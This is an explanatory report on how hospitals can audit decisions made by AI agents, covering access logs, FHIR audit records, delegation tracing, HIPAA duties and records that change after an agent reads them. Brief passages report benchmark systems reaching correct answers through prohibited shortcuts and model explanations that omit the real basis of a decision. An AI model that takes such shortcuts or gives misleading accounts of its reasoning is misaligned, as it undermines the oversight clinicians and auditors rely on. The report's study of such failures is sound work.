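# Auditing Autonomous AI Decisions in Healthcare: What It Demands of the Data, and How Regulators and Hospitals Have Responded

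## What does it mean to audit a decision made by an AI in healthcare?

An audit of a clinical decision is a review of how the people and systems involved reached it. Hospitals have long done this for human decisions. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes morbidity and mortality conferences, where clinicians go back over missed diagnoses and ask what the team knew at each step and why it did or did not order a test. The answers come from the patient's chart and from colleagues who were there. When software has made part of the decision, there is no colleague to question about that part, so the review has to rely on whatever the hospital's systems stored.

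Clinicians have used clinical decision support for decades. These programs give them patient-specific information or recommendations, and the simplest are fixed rules and scores. AI agents are a newer kind of software. They are built on an AI model, usually a large language model, and pursue a goal over several steps, fetching data and using other programs as they go. Ardic (2026), in *Clinical AI agents*, concluded from a short review of the field that the evidence on clinical agents still comes mostly from technical validation and proof-of-concept systems. Few researchers have followed agents prospectively in routine care.

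### How an agent handles one case

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. When a patient is newly diagnosed with it, the doctor has to decide whether to prescribe an anticoagulant, which makes clots less likely but bleeding more likely.

The CHA2DS2-VASc score, an older tool for part of this decision, estimates the risk of stroke from a fixed list of inputs: congestive heart failure, hypertension, age, diabetes, an earlier stroke or clot, vascular disease and sex. Most add one point, but an earlier stroke or clot adds two. Age adds one point from 65 to 74 and two from 75 onward, so the total runs from 0 to 9. An entry in the chart may be wrong, but an auditor can tell which entries the score used because its definition lists them.

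An agent has no such list. Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, sketch how one might treat the same patient. Their scenario is an illustration and describes no working product, but researchers have built test systems that run in much the same way. In outline:

1. The agent receives a task: its role, the patient's identifier, the date and what it has to deliver.
2. It queries the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's computer system of record for each patient. One query might fetch the problem list and another the kidney function results. The model reads what comes back and decides what to ask for next.
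3. It retrieves guidelines and calls other tools, such as a calculator for the stroke score or a check for drug interactions.
4. It writes a recommendation and, if its permissions allow, prepares or places an order.
5. A clinician accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation, or the agent acts without waiting for one.

The second step can be long. The benchmark *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) turned real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists into 100 tasks. Agents worked in a test EHR through FHIR, the widely used standard for exchanging health data, and took an average of 27 tool calls per task. They could not see the whole record at once and had to build a picture of the patient from their own queries, much as a doctor clicks through a chart.

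The inputs to a particular recommendation are therefore determined at run time, and the design documents show only what they could include. The test environment in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) offers an agent 18 tools, nine of which read from the EHR and three of which write to it. A single reading tool covers laboratory values, vital signs and microbiology, so an auditor who knows only that the agent had this tool has almost no evidence of whether it looked at a particular kidney result. The auditor also cannot assume that the agent would do the same thing twice. The best model that Liu and colleagues tested completed 46% of tasks on a single attempt, but only 28% on all three attempts.

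### How far the agent acts alone

Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without a person approving each step. At the lowest level, the system only supplies information, such as the stroke score. At the next level, it recommends a drug or drafts an order that takes effect when a clinician signs it. Beyond that, it acts by itself within set limits and passes exceptions to a person. At the highest level, it acts alone.

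In *Agentic AI in Healthcare* (2026), Roberts and Kowalczyk, who both work for health software companies, use a colonoscopy referral to illustrate the difference between an ordinary AI assistant and an agent. An assistant might draft the message to the patient. An agent could find the eligible patient, check the required information, make contact, offer appointments, book one and send the preparation instructions, with no person involved unless the agent flags a problem. Roberts and Kowalczyk expect the most useful early agents to do this kind of administrative work, within narrow limits, and not to make diagnoses.

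One agent can have several degrees of autonomy at once. Dinc and Ardic propose limiting its autonomy by clinical scope, type of action and risk of the decision. In their example, an agent monitoring patients after surgery may fetch laboratory results and assess trends on its own, but must consult a clinician before changing a dose. How quickly to loosen such limits is a policy question. Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, reports that the American Medical Association's framework of October 2026 says AI must earn clinical authority through evidence.

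As AI agents become more autonomous, auditors have fewer human witnesses to consult. Agents also act too quickly for anyone to watch each step, and Roberts and Kowalczyk conclude that the record becomes the means of supervision. They give the example of an agent that asks insurers to approve treatment. If nobody reviewed the request because the agent was built to spare people that work, it is unclear who is responsible when a denial arrives a week later.

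### What an auditor asks

Six questions cover most of what a reviewer would want to know about the anticoagulant recommendation.

| Question | In the example |
|---|---|
| What did the agent read? | The results, notes and medication lists that its queries returned, and those it never requested |
| Under whose authority? | The person or program that started the task, and what the agent's login permitted |
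| In which version? | The kidney result as it stood at that moment, and the edition of the guideline |
| By which model? | The exact model, with its instructions and settings |
| By what steps? | The sequence of queries, calculations and drafts, including those that led nowhere |
| What did a person then do? | Who approved, changed or rejected the recommendation, when, and for what reason |

A system has traceability if an auditor can follow an output back to the data, the software version and the people behind it. The decision record is everything the hospital and its suppliers keep about one AI recommendation or action, from the inputs to the human response.

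Some of these questions are harder to answer than they look. If the agent uses a service account, a login that belongs to a program rather than a person, the login alone does not identify the clinician who set the task. The model's name may not identify the exact version used. *LeakBench* (2026), a test of agents that build clinical prediction models, logs both the model requested and the identifier the supplier returns, but its documentation warns that this does not prove the version stayed the same. The instructions around the model matter too. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a hypothetical incident with a bank's chatbot in which investigators need the model version, the prompt templates and the settings in force at the time. Hospital systems often record only part of the answer to the last question. According to *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed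 governance framework, they may log whether a clinician accepted a suggestion, but usually not why.

The hardest parts of an audit are establishing which data the agent read, whether that data has changed since, and whether anyone can reproduce the reasoning. Checking for changes requires point-in-time reconstruction, which means showing the data exactly as it stood when the AI read it. People easily confuse two procedures for reproducing the reasoning. A replay uses stored records to show what happened, without running the model again. A rerun puts the stored inputs through the model a second time to see whether it gives the same output. A hospital may be able to replay a decision without being able to rerun it.

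The clearest current statement of what auditing should achieve comes from outside medicine, in a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the Consensus in July after an international meeting of AI safety researchers. The companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. The third, auditability, is that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and check what an agent decided and did, both during its run and afterwards. Under this principle, developers should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and traces of the reasoning, including rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced the decision. Organisations that deploy agents should protect the logs and make tampering evident. A separate principle, traceable identity, covers which agent did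 what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation.

None of this is legally binding on hospitals, because the document is a consensus among researchers. Some of the items it lists are also much harder to record than others. Recording that the agent fetched a kidney result is ordinary software engineering, but recording how much that result influenced the recommendation is a research problem.

### Logs, provenance, explanations and accuracy

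People who call an AI system auditable may be referring to any of four things: logs, provenance, explanations or evaluations of accuracy. A log is a time-stamped list of events that a system records automatically, for example that an AI agent requested a kidney test result at 10:42. Provenance is a record of where a piece of data and every change to it came from, for example that the laboratory entered the result at 08:15 and corrected it at 11:30. The agent's log would not show that correction. An explanation gives the reasons for the agent's recommendation. An evaluation of accuracy compares the agent's outputs with some standard of the right answer, usually over many cases.

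Explanations are the most tempting substitute for the others because a language model will write a fluent one on request. Bao and colleagues point out that an agent's transcript shows what it did, while its written explanation may omit the findings that led to a decision. They built an agent, Decision2Care, that writes no reasoning. At each step, its model gives a probability for every option, and fixed rules turn the probabilities into actions. The system logs the question, the available clinical information, the probabilities and the rule.

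That log is very thorough, but the agent still made mistakes. The researchers ran it on past records of 546 emergency admissions. It was confident enough in 269 of its diagnoses not to refer them to a clinician, and four of those were wrong. Using the log, the researchers traced each error to a single imaging report, after which the agent's confidence rose from below 0.5 to above 0.7. When they removed the report and repeated the diagnosis, three of the four came out right. The error count also depends on someone's choice of the right answer, and one of these errors is debatable. The patient had a scan the day after gallbladder surgery, and the agent diagnosed the bleeding described in the scan report, but the official answer was the inflammation that had led to the operation.

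A correct result can conceal unsafe decisions made along the way. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replayed real cardiology admissions stage by stage, giving AI systems only the evidence available at each stage. Among runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% on one Chinese hospital's cases and 76.2% on American emergency admissions included at least one decision with moderate or severe potential for harm. In most failures, the system omitted an urgent action or reached a conclusion too early. The ratings describe what could have followed had someone acted on the advice, and no patient was exposed to it. An AI judge did most of the scoring, with physicians rating a sample to calibrate it, and the judge and clinicians differed most on potential harm. The exact percentages should therefore be read with some caution, but the gap between reaching an acceptable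 diagnosis and reaching it safely is too large to be explained by scoring noise.

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap of the same kind. The researchers gave 16 systems 750 questions about real patient records, such as whether staff had followed a protocol, and logged every retrieval. The best system answered 76.1% correctly. When the researchers stopped giving credit for correct answers that relied on prohibited shortcuts, scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points and the ranking changed. The shortcuts were visible only in the logs, so a hospital that checked only final answers would have counted those answers as successes.

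A sound decision can still be impossible to trace. Suppose an agent recommends the right anticoagulant and the patient does well, but the hospital keeps only the final text. No one can then establish whether the agent saw the patient's kidney result. Buying a product that keeps an audit history may not fully solve this problem. *The Trust and Transparency Problem in Commercial Agentic AI for Healthcare* (Moore, 2026) distinguishes auditing an agent's output from understanding how the system works. Users of commercial platforms typically cannot fully inspect the hidden instructions or the rules that determine which model handles a request.

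### Who asks, and what they need

A clinician deciding whether to accept a recommendation has minutes at most, and needs to see the few findings the recommendation is based on and be able to check them in the chart. A log of 27 tool calls is of little use at that moment, but the same clinician may need the full log at a mortality conference a month later.

A patient is more likely to ask which parts of their record the software used and whether a person checked the result. The Singapore companion report recommends that developers build interfaces that let end users inspect what an agent did on their behalf. In a hospital, though, the end user is generally the clinician, so patients would not see this interface unless the hospital arranged it.

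Safety investigators look for patterns, which a single decision record cannot show. For assistants that draft clinical notes, *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* lists among investigators' needs how often clinicians accepted suggestions with minimal edits and what approvals preceded the expansion from a few early users to wider use. If nearly all clinicians accept nearly all suggestions, the approval on any one record is weaker evidence of careful review than it seems.

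Regulators are concerned with the product everywhere it is used. EU law divides the duties between the provider, which puts an AI system on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime, partly so that emerging risks can be identified after sale.

A court asks the narrowest question and sets the strictest standard of proof for records. It examines one patient's case, often years later, when the laboratory may have corrected the kidney result and the supplier may have withdrawn the model. It needs to know what the agent read at the time and who approved its output. Because the parties have reasons to dispute each other's evidence, it also needs grounds for believing that nobody has altered the record since.

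## Can a hospital tell which patient data an AI agent read?

The EHR's access log alone gives a hospital only a partial record of which patient data an AI agent read. It usually shows which login opened which part of a patient's record, and when. To establish what the agent read, the hospital also needs the agent's own log and a way to match the two.

### What access logs were built for

Whenever someone opens, changes or prints part of a chart, the EHR logs the login, the patient, the time and the type of action. Hospitals use these logs mainly to catch staff who look at records without a reason. Many employees need charts quickly, often in an emergency, so hospitals tend to grant broad access and check afterwards. A nurse who opens a neighbour's chart, or the chart of a patient on another ward, may have to explain why.

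The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (2024) described a hospital physician who opened more than 3,900 charts without authorisation. The commissioner's *PHIPA Decision 298* (2025) concerns a physician who searched an EHR shared by several hospitals for newborn boys, then offered the parents circumcisions for their sons at his private clinic. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, he made 146 searches in three weeks. The hospital learned of the searches after two parents complained.

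This kind of policing depends on each login belonging to one person, whom the privacy office can ask for a reason.

### What a log entry contains

FHIR includes a standard format for these entries, called AuditEvent. HL7, the standards body that maintains FHIR, specifies the format in *Resource AuditEvent*, with fields for who did what, where, when and why. The names below come from the draft of FHIR's sixth release, and some differ from those in the fifth, the current published release.

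| Field | What it holds | In the anticoagulant example |
|---|---|---|
| action, occurred | The type of action and when it happened | Read, 10:42 |
| agent | Each participant, with a mark for the one who made the request | The doctor, the AI agent's software and the EHR server |
| agent.policy | The rule or login token that authorised a participant | The token issued for this session |
| authorization | The purpose of use | Treatment |
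| patient | The person whose data the participants used | The patient with atrial fibrillation |
| entity | The data used, or the query that requested it | The kidney result |
| basedOn | The order or request behind the event | The doctor's request for a review |
| source | The system reporting the event | The EHR server |

In FHIR, an "agent" is any participant, including a person, so an entry with an agent field does not necessarily involve AI. A valid entry needs only a category, the time of recording, one participant and the system that reported the event, so it can omit both the patient and the data.

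IHE, an industry initiative that writes detailed instructions for using health data standards, narrows these choices. IHE's *Basic Audit Log Patterns (BALP)* defines which fields to fill in when a system reads, creates, changes, deletes or searches for data. IHE also publishes sample entries. In this one, shortened here, an app reads a list in a patient's record for a named user:

```
recorded  2020-04-29 09:49 UTC
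action    read
agent     SampleApp      (application)
agent     JohnSmith      (recipient, requestor)
          policy: C187CC480FAC40A0936902D8BC324F5F
entity    John Schmidt   (patient)
entity    List           (the data read)
entity    76d148b6-...   (request ID)
```

The entry records the user and the app separately. The policy value identifies the login token, and the request ID lets an auditor find the app's own entry for the same request. If an AI agent left an entry like this every time it read data, hospitals would have a good record of who read what.

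Audit logs record much less about searches. HL7 tells systems to store the whole search request but not the contents of the response, because storing them would duplicate sensitive information and an auditor could recover them by repeating the search. IHE's general search pattern omits even the number of results. This is enough to catch snoopers, whose offence is having searched at all, but it leaves a serious gap in auditing agents, which find much of their information by searching. A search for kidney results can leave the same entry whether the EHR returned five results or a single old one. Repeating the search a month later returns what the EHR contains then, which may differ from what the agent received.

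### Where the logs fail for agents

If forty doctors use an anticoagulation agent that has one service account, the agent's entries in the access log all show the same login, and none identifies the doctor who set the task. HL7 acknowledges in its field definitions that when machines exchange data, the audit system may be unable to tell who caused an event. In that case, HL7 says, systems should mark no participant as the requestor. Checks for snooping also fail, because if a doctor asked the agent about a neighbour, the log entry would look like the agent's routine work.

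The hospital could instead let the agent use the doctor's login. The log then contains a person's name, but entries for charts the doctor opened and charts the agent opened may look identical. A reviewer could conclude that the doctor saw a kidney result that only the software had fetched. A separate line for the application, as in IHE's sample, prevents this confusion if the agent's software identifies itself. Both arrangements are in use. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises a vendor's survey of 250 US health care leaders, in which 35% reported that agents use clinicians' identities, 16% that they use service accounts alone, and 46% that they use a mixture.

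Sub-agents make it harder to tell which data an agent read. The main agent might have a second agent read the laboratory results and return a two-sentence summary. The EHR logs the second agent's access, possibly under the main agent's account. The main agent then writes the recommendation without receiving the results themselves, but an auditor with only the access log would probably assume that it had received them.

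Bulk queries create the opposite problem, too many log entries. When a search returns data on several patients, IHE's pattern requires one entry per patient. An agent that searches for everyone with atrial fibrillation who isn't on an anticoagulant could produce hundreds of entries at once and then work on only one patient. The log would correctly show whose data left the EHR, but most of those patients' data would have played no part in any decision.

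Many systems read from copies of patient data. An agent might use an overnight extract of the EHR, a search index built from clinical notes, or notes it saved while handling an earlier case. The EHR logs the copying but not the agent's later reads of the copy. An auditor needs a log from the system that holds the copy and a record of when that system last refreshed it.

Finally, the hospital often has only half the evidence. Its EHR server logs the requests that arrive, while the vendor's servers log what the agent did with the responses. Matching the two logs by patient and time is unreliable when an agent makes dozens of requests in quick succession, and even less reliable if the two systems' clocks disagree. IHE therefore recommends that both sides record the request ID whenever a request carries one. HL7 expects the client and the server to log the same event separately, and treats an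 event that appears in only one log as a possible sign of a security problem. A hospital can't compare the logs if its contract gives it no access to the vendor's.

### An AI tool that never opened a chart

An agent can also obtain patient data without accessing the EHR, as happened at an Ontario hospital in September 2024. The commissioner's office set out the hospital's account of the incident in a letter, *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025).

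A physician left a hospital in June 2023. Contrary to hospital policy, his personal email address was on the invitation to its online hepatology rounds, where doctors discussed patients with liver disease. The organiser did not remove him when he left, so the meeting stayed in his personal calendar. In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai, an AI transcription tool that the hospital had not approved, on his own device. On 23 September the tool found the link in his calendar, joined the rounds and recorded them without notice, although the physician himself no longer attended them (Scassa, *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*).

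The doctors discussed seven patients, and the transcript included names, diagnoses, medical notes and treatment. After the meeting, the tool emailed a summary and access to the transcript to the 65 people on the invitation. Fewer may have received it, because 53 told the hospital that they had either deleted the email or never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital.

No one had opened a chart, so the EHR's access log could not have revealed the breach. The hospital found out because the tool emailed its summary, and might never have known if the tool had only stored the transcript.

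Finding out what the vendor still held was harder. The hospital told the physician to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but the physician did not respond. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario concluded that the hospital, as custodian of the information, should have asked the company directly. The office also recommended auditing how the hospital withdraws access from departing staff, and using a virtual lobby where the host of each meeting admits participants one by one. A lobby would work even against software the hospital does not know about.

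### Was the data available, fetched, shown to the model or influential?

"The agent read the kidney result" can mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The result was available to the agent | The permissions and tools in force at the time |
| The agent fetched it | The EHR's access log and a stored copy of the response |
| It was in the model's context | The exact text that the agent's software sent to the model |
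| It influenced the recommendation | Experiments on the model |

An auditor can easily reconstruct which data was available to the agent if the hospital keeps old versions of its permissions, but the access log may not contain them. A login token usually has a scope, which limits what its holder may do, but even the most detailed of IHE's patterns for logging tokens leaves the scope out. The auditor has to take the token's identifier from the log entry and look up the scope in the system that issued the token.

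Data that an agent fetches does not always reach the model's context, which is the text the model works from at a given step. The software between the EHR and the model may shorten a long response, drop some fields or replace old results with a summary. The EHR cannot log these changes because they happen after the data leaves it. Only the agent's own software can log them, and a vendor that stores the list of tool calls but not the text sent to the model has no record of what the model received.

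Logs can sometimes rule out that a piece of data influenced a recommendation, but they cannot prove that it did. If the kidney result never reached the model, either directly or in a summary, it cannot have affected the recommendation. A result that did reach the model may have had a large effect or none, and the model's own explanation doesn't prove which. Removing the result and repeating the decision, as the developers of Decision2Care did with imaging reports, gives better evidence, but a hospital can only do that if it can still run the model.

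### Recording on whose behalf an agent acts

Better use of existing fields would solve part of the identity problem. An AuditEvent can already name the doctor, the AI agent, the login token and the purpose. It can list several participants, but it has no field for the order in which they passed authority to one another. An auditor needs that order when a doctor instructs an agent that instructs a sub-agent.

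A proposal for recording it comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), where engineers develop technical standards for the internet. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, describe four types of record. Their own examples involve calendars and email, but the scheme carries over to the anticoagulant case:

1. An interaction record holds the doctor's request to review the patient.
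2. A delegation record shows that the main agent allowed a sub-agent to read laboratory results, and nothing else, for the next half hour.
3. An action record shows that the sub-agent read the kidney result on behalf of the doctor. It includes the whole chain, from doctor to main agent to sub-agent.
4. An authorisation transition record shows that the doctor approved the draft order, which gave the main agent permission to place it.

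All four carry the same trace identifier, and each points to the event that led to it. No participant may remove or reorder the earlier names in the chain. An auditor who starts from the kidney result can therefore work back to the doctor's request. The auditor can also put the transition records in order to work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment.

Each participant writes its own records, so the EHR would log the request as it arrived, whatever the agent reported about it. Kuehlewind and Birkholz do not rely on the agent's records alone, because the agent is what is being audited. Separate records would fix the service account problem if the agent's software passes the doctor's identity with every request.

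The sample records have no field for purpose, so an auditor would have to infer it from the doctor's request, which may be as short as "check this patient". FHIR's purpose field is more useful than the request for sorting and searching, and a hospital could fill it in from the login token, as IHE proposes. But a general code such as "treatment" would not distinguish an anticoagulation review from any other clinical task, so it makes sense to keep both the request and the code.

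The scheme also creates a privacy risk. Prompts and tool responses contain patient data, and a shared identifier lets outsiders link a person's activity across services. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest that action records refer to tool outputs by a hash, a short value calculated from the data. An auditor can use the hash to check whether a stored copy has changed but cannot use it to recover lost data, so the hospital would have to store the data separately.

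This is an early draft with no official standing. Its field names are placeholders, and its first version expired on 19 November 2026 under the standard six-month limit for Internet-Drafts. According to the draft, the scheme fails if a service refuses to log what happened or if the operators of all the systems collude.

### What HIPAA requires

In the United States, the main rules on access logs come from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Its Security Rule applies to hospitals, insurers and other covered organisations, and to the companies that handle patient data for them. An AI vendor that processes a hospital's records is usually one of those companies.

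Four provisions matter here:

- **Audit controls.** Under 45 CFR 164.312(b), organisations must have mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems containing or using electronic patient data. The rule does not list the fields that a log must contain.
- **Activity review.** Section 164.308 requires them to review records of that activity regularly, including audit logs and access reports.
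- **Accounting of disclosures.** Section 164.528, which belongs to the separate Privacy Rule, has long given patients the right to a list of certain disclosures of their data over the previous six years. It exempts disclosures for treatment, payment and health care operations.
- **Retention.** Section 164.316 requires organisations to keep the documentation that the Security Rule demands for six years from its creation, or from when it was last in effect if that is later.

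A system that logs every reading under one service account may well have an audit mechanism in the sense of 164.312(b), even though nobody could use the log to identify the doctor behind a request. A patient who requests an accounting of disclosures will also rarely learn that an AI agent used their record, because an agent that reads a chart inside the hospital discloses nothing to an outsider, and sending the data to a vendor for treatment is normally exempt. IHE likewise notes that only a few kinds of export belong in an American accounting.

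Compliance advisers disagree about whether the six-year period covers the logs themselves. The documentation covered by 164.316 consists of written policies and procedures, and written records of any action, activity or assessment the rule requires organisations to document. Under the broad reading, an access log is such a record. Under the narrow reading, the rule requires hospitals to record and review activity but not to document each access, so they must keep their policies and review results for six years but may delete raw logs sooner. The narrow reading fits the wording better, but it is a poor guide to how long a hospital should keep an agent's logs, because questions about a patient's care can arise years later.

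A stricter version of the Security Rule is only a proposal, although some blogs describe it as if it were already in force. The US Department of Health and Human Services published it in the Federal Register on 6 January 2025 as *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025). It received nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. The department had planned to issue a final rule in May 2026. In July 2026 the law firm McDermott reported, in *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026), that the government's regulatory agenda now listed the rule as a long-term action, with a projected date of July 2027. The law firm Clark Hill explains in *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) that such dates are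 planning estimates and that organisations must keep following the existing rule.

The proposal had not become law by November 2026, when the EHR Association, the trade association for EHR vendors, was still urging changes to it. In *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026), the association expects either a final rule or a fresh proposal. It also cites the proposed 164.312(b) as an encryption standard, whereas the current 164.312(b) covers audit controls. Anyone who finds that section number in a vendor's compliance document may need to check which version the vendor means.

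In November 2026 the department announced changes to the HIPAA Privacy Rule that give patients faster access to their records. The changes also govern how organisations share health data with apps, as Hughes (2026) reported in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*. They did not enact the Security Rule proposal, though news of them may add to the confusion.

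## Can it tell whether that data has changed since?

A hospital can tell whether data has changed since an AI agent read it only if someone kept the earlier version, a copy of what the agent received, or a hash of that copy. Many systems keep just the latest value. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that most EHR systems do not keep a full history of modifications, and that hospitals rarely extract it even when it exists.

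### Why patient records keep changing

Laboratories correct some results after releasing them, and how often depends on what one counts. The review *Errors within the total laboratory testing process* cites an analysis in which laboratories had to correct 0.01% of reported results. Even at that rate, a laboratory that reports three million results a year would correct about 300 of them. In a pilot at ten primary care centres, described in *Clinical laboratory services for primary healthcare centers in urban cities*, the laboratory amended results for 142 of 32,692 samples, or about 0.4%. *Key incidents identified by the Royal College of Pathologists of Australasia* (Jayanetti, Roxby and Badrick, 2025) describes a monitoring programme, made up mostly of Australian laboratories, that tracks amended reports with a significant impact on patients. It flags any laboratory whose rate falls outside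 the best 80%. In 2024 that cut-off averaged 47.7 per 100,000 episodes, an episode usually being one request for tests.

Results also move between patient files. Hospitals may create a temporary file for someone who arrives in an emergency, or a duplicate when a clerk mistypes a patient's details, and merge it with the main file later. *Factors influencing digital review of pathology test results in an inpatient setting* (Challen, Tsaneva-Atanasova and colleagues, 2020) examined 1,770,775 abnormal haematology and biochemistry results that an English hospital released over three years. The hospital later moved 7.69% of them to another patient identifier. Nearly all of these stayed with the same person, but 2,386 moved to a different person. The researchers had only the latest revision of each result, so they could not count the values the laboratory had corrected.

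Merging files can make it look as if an agent overlooked a result. An agent that searched the main file before the merge would not have found a result in the temporary file. After the merge, that result appears in the main file under its original date.

Staff enter many facts well after the event. Albu and colleagues give the example of a nurse who records a wound observation at 10:13 but dates it 08:20, the estimated time of the visit. In *Effect of a Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring System*, vital signs reached the record an average of 44.7 minutes after measurement without wireless transfer, and 4.3 minutes with it. In the control group of *Using voice to create inpatient progress notes*, colleagues could read a doctor's progress note a median of 190 minutes after the doctor had seen the patient. Doctors also give some orders aloud and document them later, as *Data Challenges With Real-Time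 Safety Event Detection And Clinical Decision Support* points out. For three common diseases, *Temporal relationship of computed and structured diagnoses in electronic health record data* found average delays of up to 389 days between when laboratory values first supported a diagnosis and when someone entered it.

Doctors may also amend a note after signing it. If a colleague has already copied a passage into another note, the amendment does not change the copy.

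Sometimes the stored value stays the same but its meaning changes. Albu and colleagues warn that some databases keep no history of the units linked to a measurement. Suppose a hospital switches creatinine, a measure of kidney function, from mg/dL to µmol/L and updates the stored unit without converting the old values. An old result of 1.1 mg/dL then appears as 1.1 µmol/L, which is too low by a factor of about 88.

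Diagnosis records for a past year can also keep changing. *Temporal Variability in Diagnosis Code Distributions Across Extraction Time Points* (Lee, Kumagai and colleagues, 2026) compared extracts from October 2023, 2024 and 2025 of the diagnoses that five Japanese hospitals had dated to 2022. Between the first and last extracts, the total rose by only 0.05%, from 775,058 to 775,475, but one group of ear disorders fell by 20%, from 1,331 records to 1,065, type 2 diabetes gained 191 records, and one hospital lost 3% of its records. A stable total is therefore poor evidence that individual records have stayed the same. The researchers used the same mapping from local to international codes each time, so a revised mapping cannot explain the differences. They suspect that doctors entered provisional diagnoses to justify tests and removed them later, and that a database change in May 2024 also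 contributed, but they could not confirm either.

### What changed in 22 days at Yale

*Assessment of the integrity of real-time electronic health record data* (Liu, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) measured day-to-day changes in the data warehouse at Yale New Haven Health, a copy of hospital data organised for analysis. The study compared 22 daily snapshots taken between 12 April and 3 May 2025. The warehouse held records for about 2.4 million patients.

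| Change since the previous day | Median number of patients |
|---|---|
| New patient | 817 |
| Changed identifier | 642 |
| Changed demographic details | 488 |
| Deleted | 118 |
| Merged | 70 |

The researchers also tracked discharge times and discharge status. By the last day, one or both had changed for 814 patients with hospital stays and 7,624 with outpatient visits. These entries mostly stopped changing within four to seven days, but a large batch of outpatient changes arrived on 2 May, possibly from a monthly update.

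The count of changed identifiers is approximate. The identifiers were unreliable, so the researchers matched patients by sex, date of birth, race and ethnicity, and many of the 2.4 million people share all four. They did not look at laboratory results. They worked on a version of the warehouse converted to a common research format, and they think the conversion caused some of the instability. The cause matters less for an audit, because an agent that reads a converted copy is exposed to every change in it.

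Copying data can also destroy history that the original system kept. *The Generalizability of a Medication Administration Discrepancy Detection System* describes a data-loading fault that overwrote the initial values of medication orders. An auditor using that copy would compare the doses nurses gave with orders that doctors wrote afterward.

*Mind the Performance Gap* (2021) compared the live data behind a deployed hospital model with data later drawn from a warehouse. It traced the inconsistencies to differences between the two pipelines and to entries that changed after the fact. The overall effect on the model's performance was small, which is reassuring when judging the model over thousands of patients. But an audit concerns one patient, whose data may be among the few entries that changed.

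### The two times of a fact

Every fact in a patient record has a time when it was true of the patient and a time when the system recorded it. Database designers call these valid time and transaction time, and they call a database that keeps both bitemporal. For a blood test, valid time is when the nurse took the sample, and transaction time is when the result became available.

Albu and colleagues note that a positive microbiology result often arrives more than a day after the nurse takes the blood. They advise researchers to use the sample time to work out when a patient fell ill, and the result time to work out what data could have been available to a model.

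Point-in-time reconstruction needs both the sample time and the result time. Suppose a nurse takes blood on Monday and the laboratory reports bacteria in it on Tuesday. An auditor with only the sample time would think that an agent working on Monday evening had ignored an infection. With only the result time, the auditor might think the infection began on Tuesday.

Researchers call the first kind of error temporal leakage, and it is common. Chen and colleagues cite a review of 92 studies that predicted events during a hospital stay, 37 of which used diagnosis codes that the hospital finalised only after discharge. In their own experiment with cardiology cases, AI systems given the complete record made claims that the evidence at that stage did not support in 1,622 of 5,700 recorded failures, compared with 627 of 4,321 when they received the evidence stage by stage. An auditor who gives today's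 chart to a reviewer, human or AI, risks the same error. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends reconstructing the information visible at the time of the query and freezing it.

Some hospital data does not show when a laboratory result became available. In data from German university hospitals, *Challenges in detecting and predicting adverse drug events* found laboratory values with identical timestamps for sampling, ordering, receipt, analysis and transmission. The real times can be recovered only if another system holds them.

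### A corrected creatinine result

In an invented case, a 78-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg is in hospital with a clot in a leg vein. An agent has to propose a dose of enoxaparin, an injected anticoagulant that the kidneys remove from the body, so it needs her blood level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly.

- **07:30** A nurse takes blood.
- **08:50** The laboratory releases a creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL.
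- **09:12** The agent reads the result and recommends a dose, which a doctor approves.
- **10:40** The laboratory corrects the result to 2.1 mg/dL.

The Cockcroft-Gault formula estimates how much blood the kidneys clear of creatinine each minute. For a woman it is:

```
clearance = (140 - age) x weight x 0.85 / (72 x creatinine)

at 1.1:  62 x 60 x 0.85 / (72 x 1.1) = 3162 / 79.2  = 40 mL/min
at 2.1:  62 x 60 x 0.85 / (72 x 2.1) = 3162 / 151.2 = 21 mL/min
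```

The usual treatment dose of enoxaparin is 1 mg per kg every 12 hours, or once a day if clearance is below 30 mL/min. The agent recommended 60 mg twice a day. With the corrected result, the right dose would have been 60 mg once a day. The next day the woman bled, and the hospital reviewed the decision.

**If the database overwrites old values,** the auditor finds one row:

| Sample taken | Creatinine |
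|---|---|
| 07:30 | 2.1 |

The sample was taken almost two hours before the recommendation, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that the agent ignored or misread a result that called for half the dose, and nothing in the table shows otherwise. A "last modified" time of 10:40 would show that something had changed, but not what the earlier value was.

**If the database keeps versions,** the auditor finds two:

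| Sample taken | Creatinine | In the system from | In the system until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07:30 | 1.1 | 08:50 | 10:40 |
| 07:30 | 2.1 | 10:40 | now |

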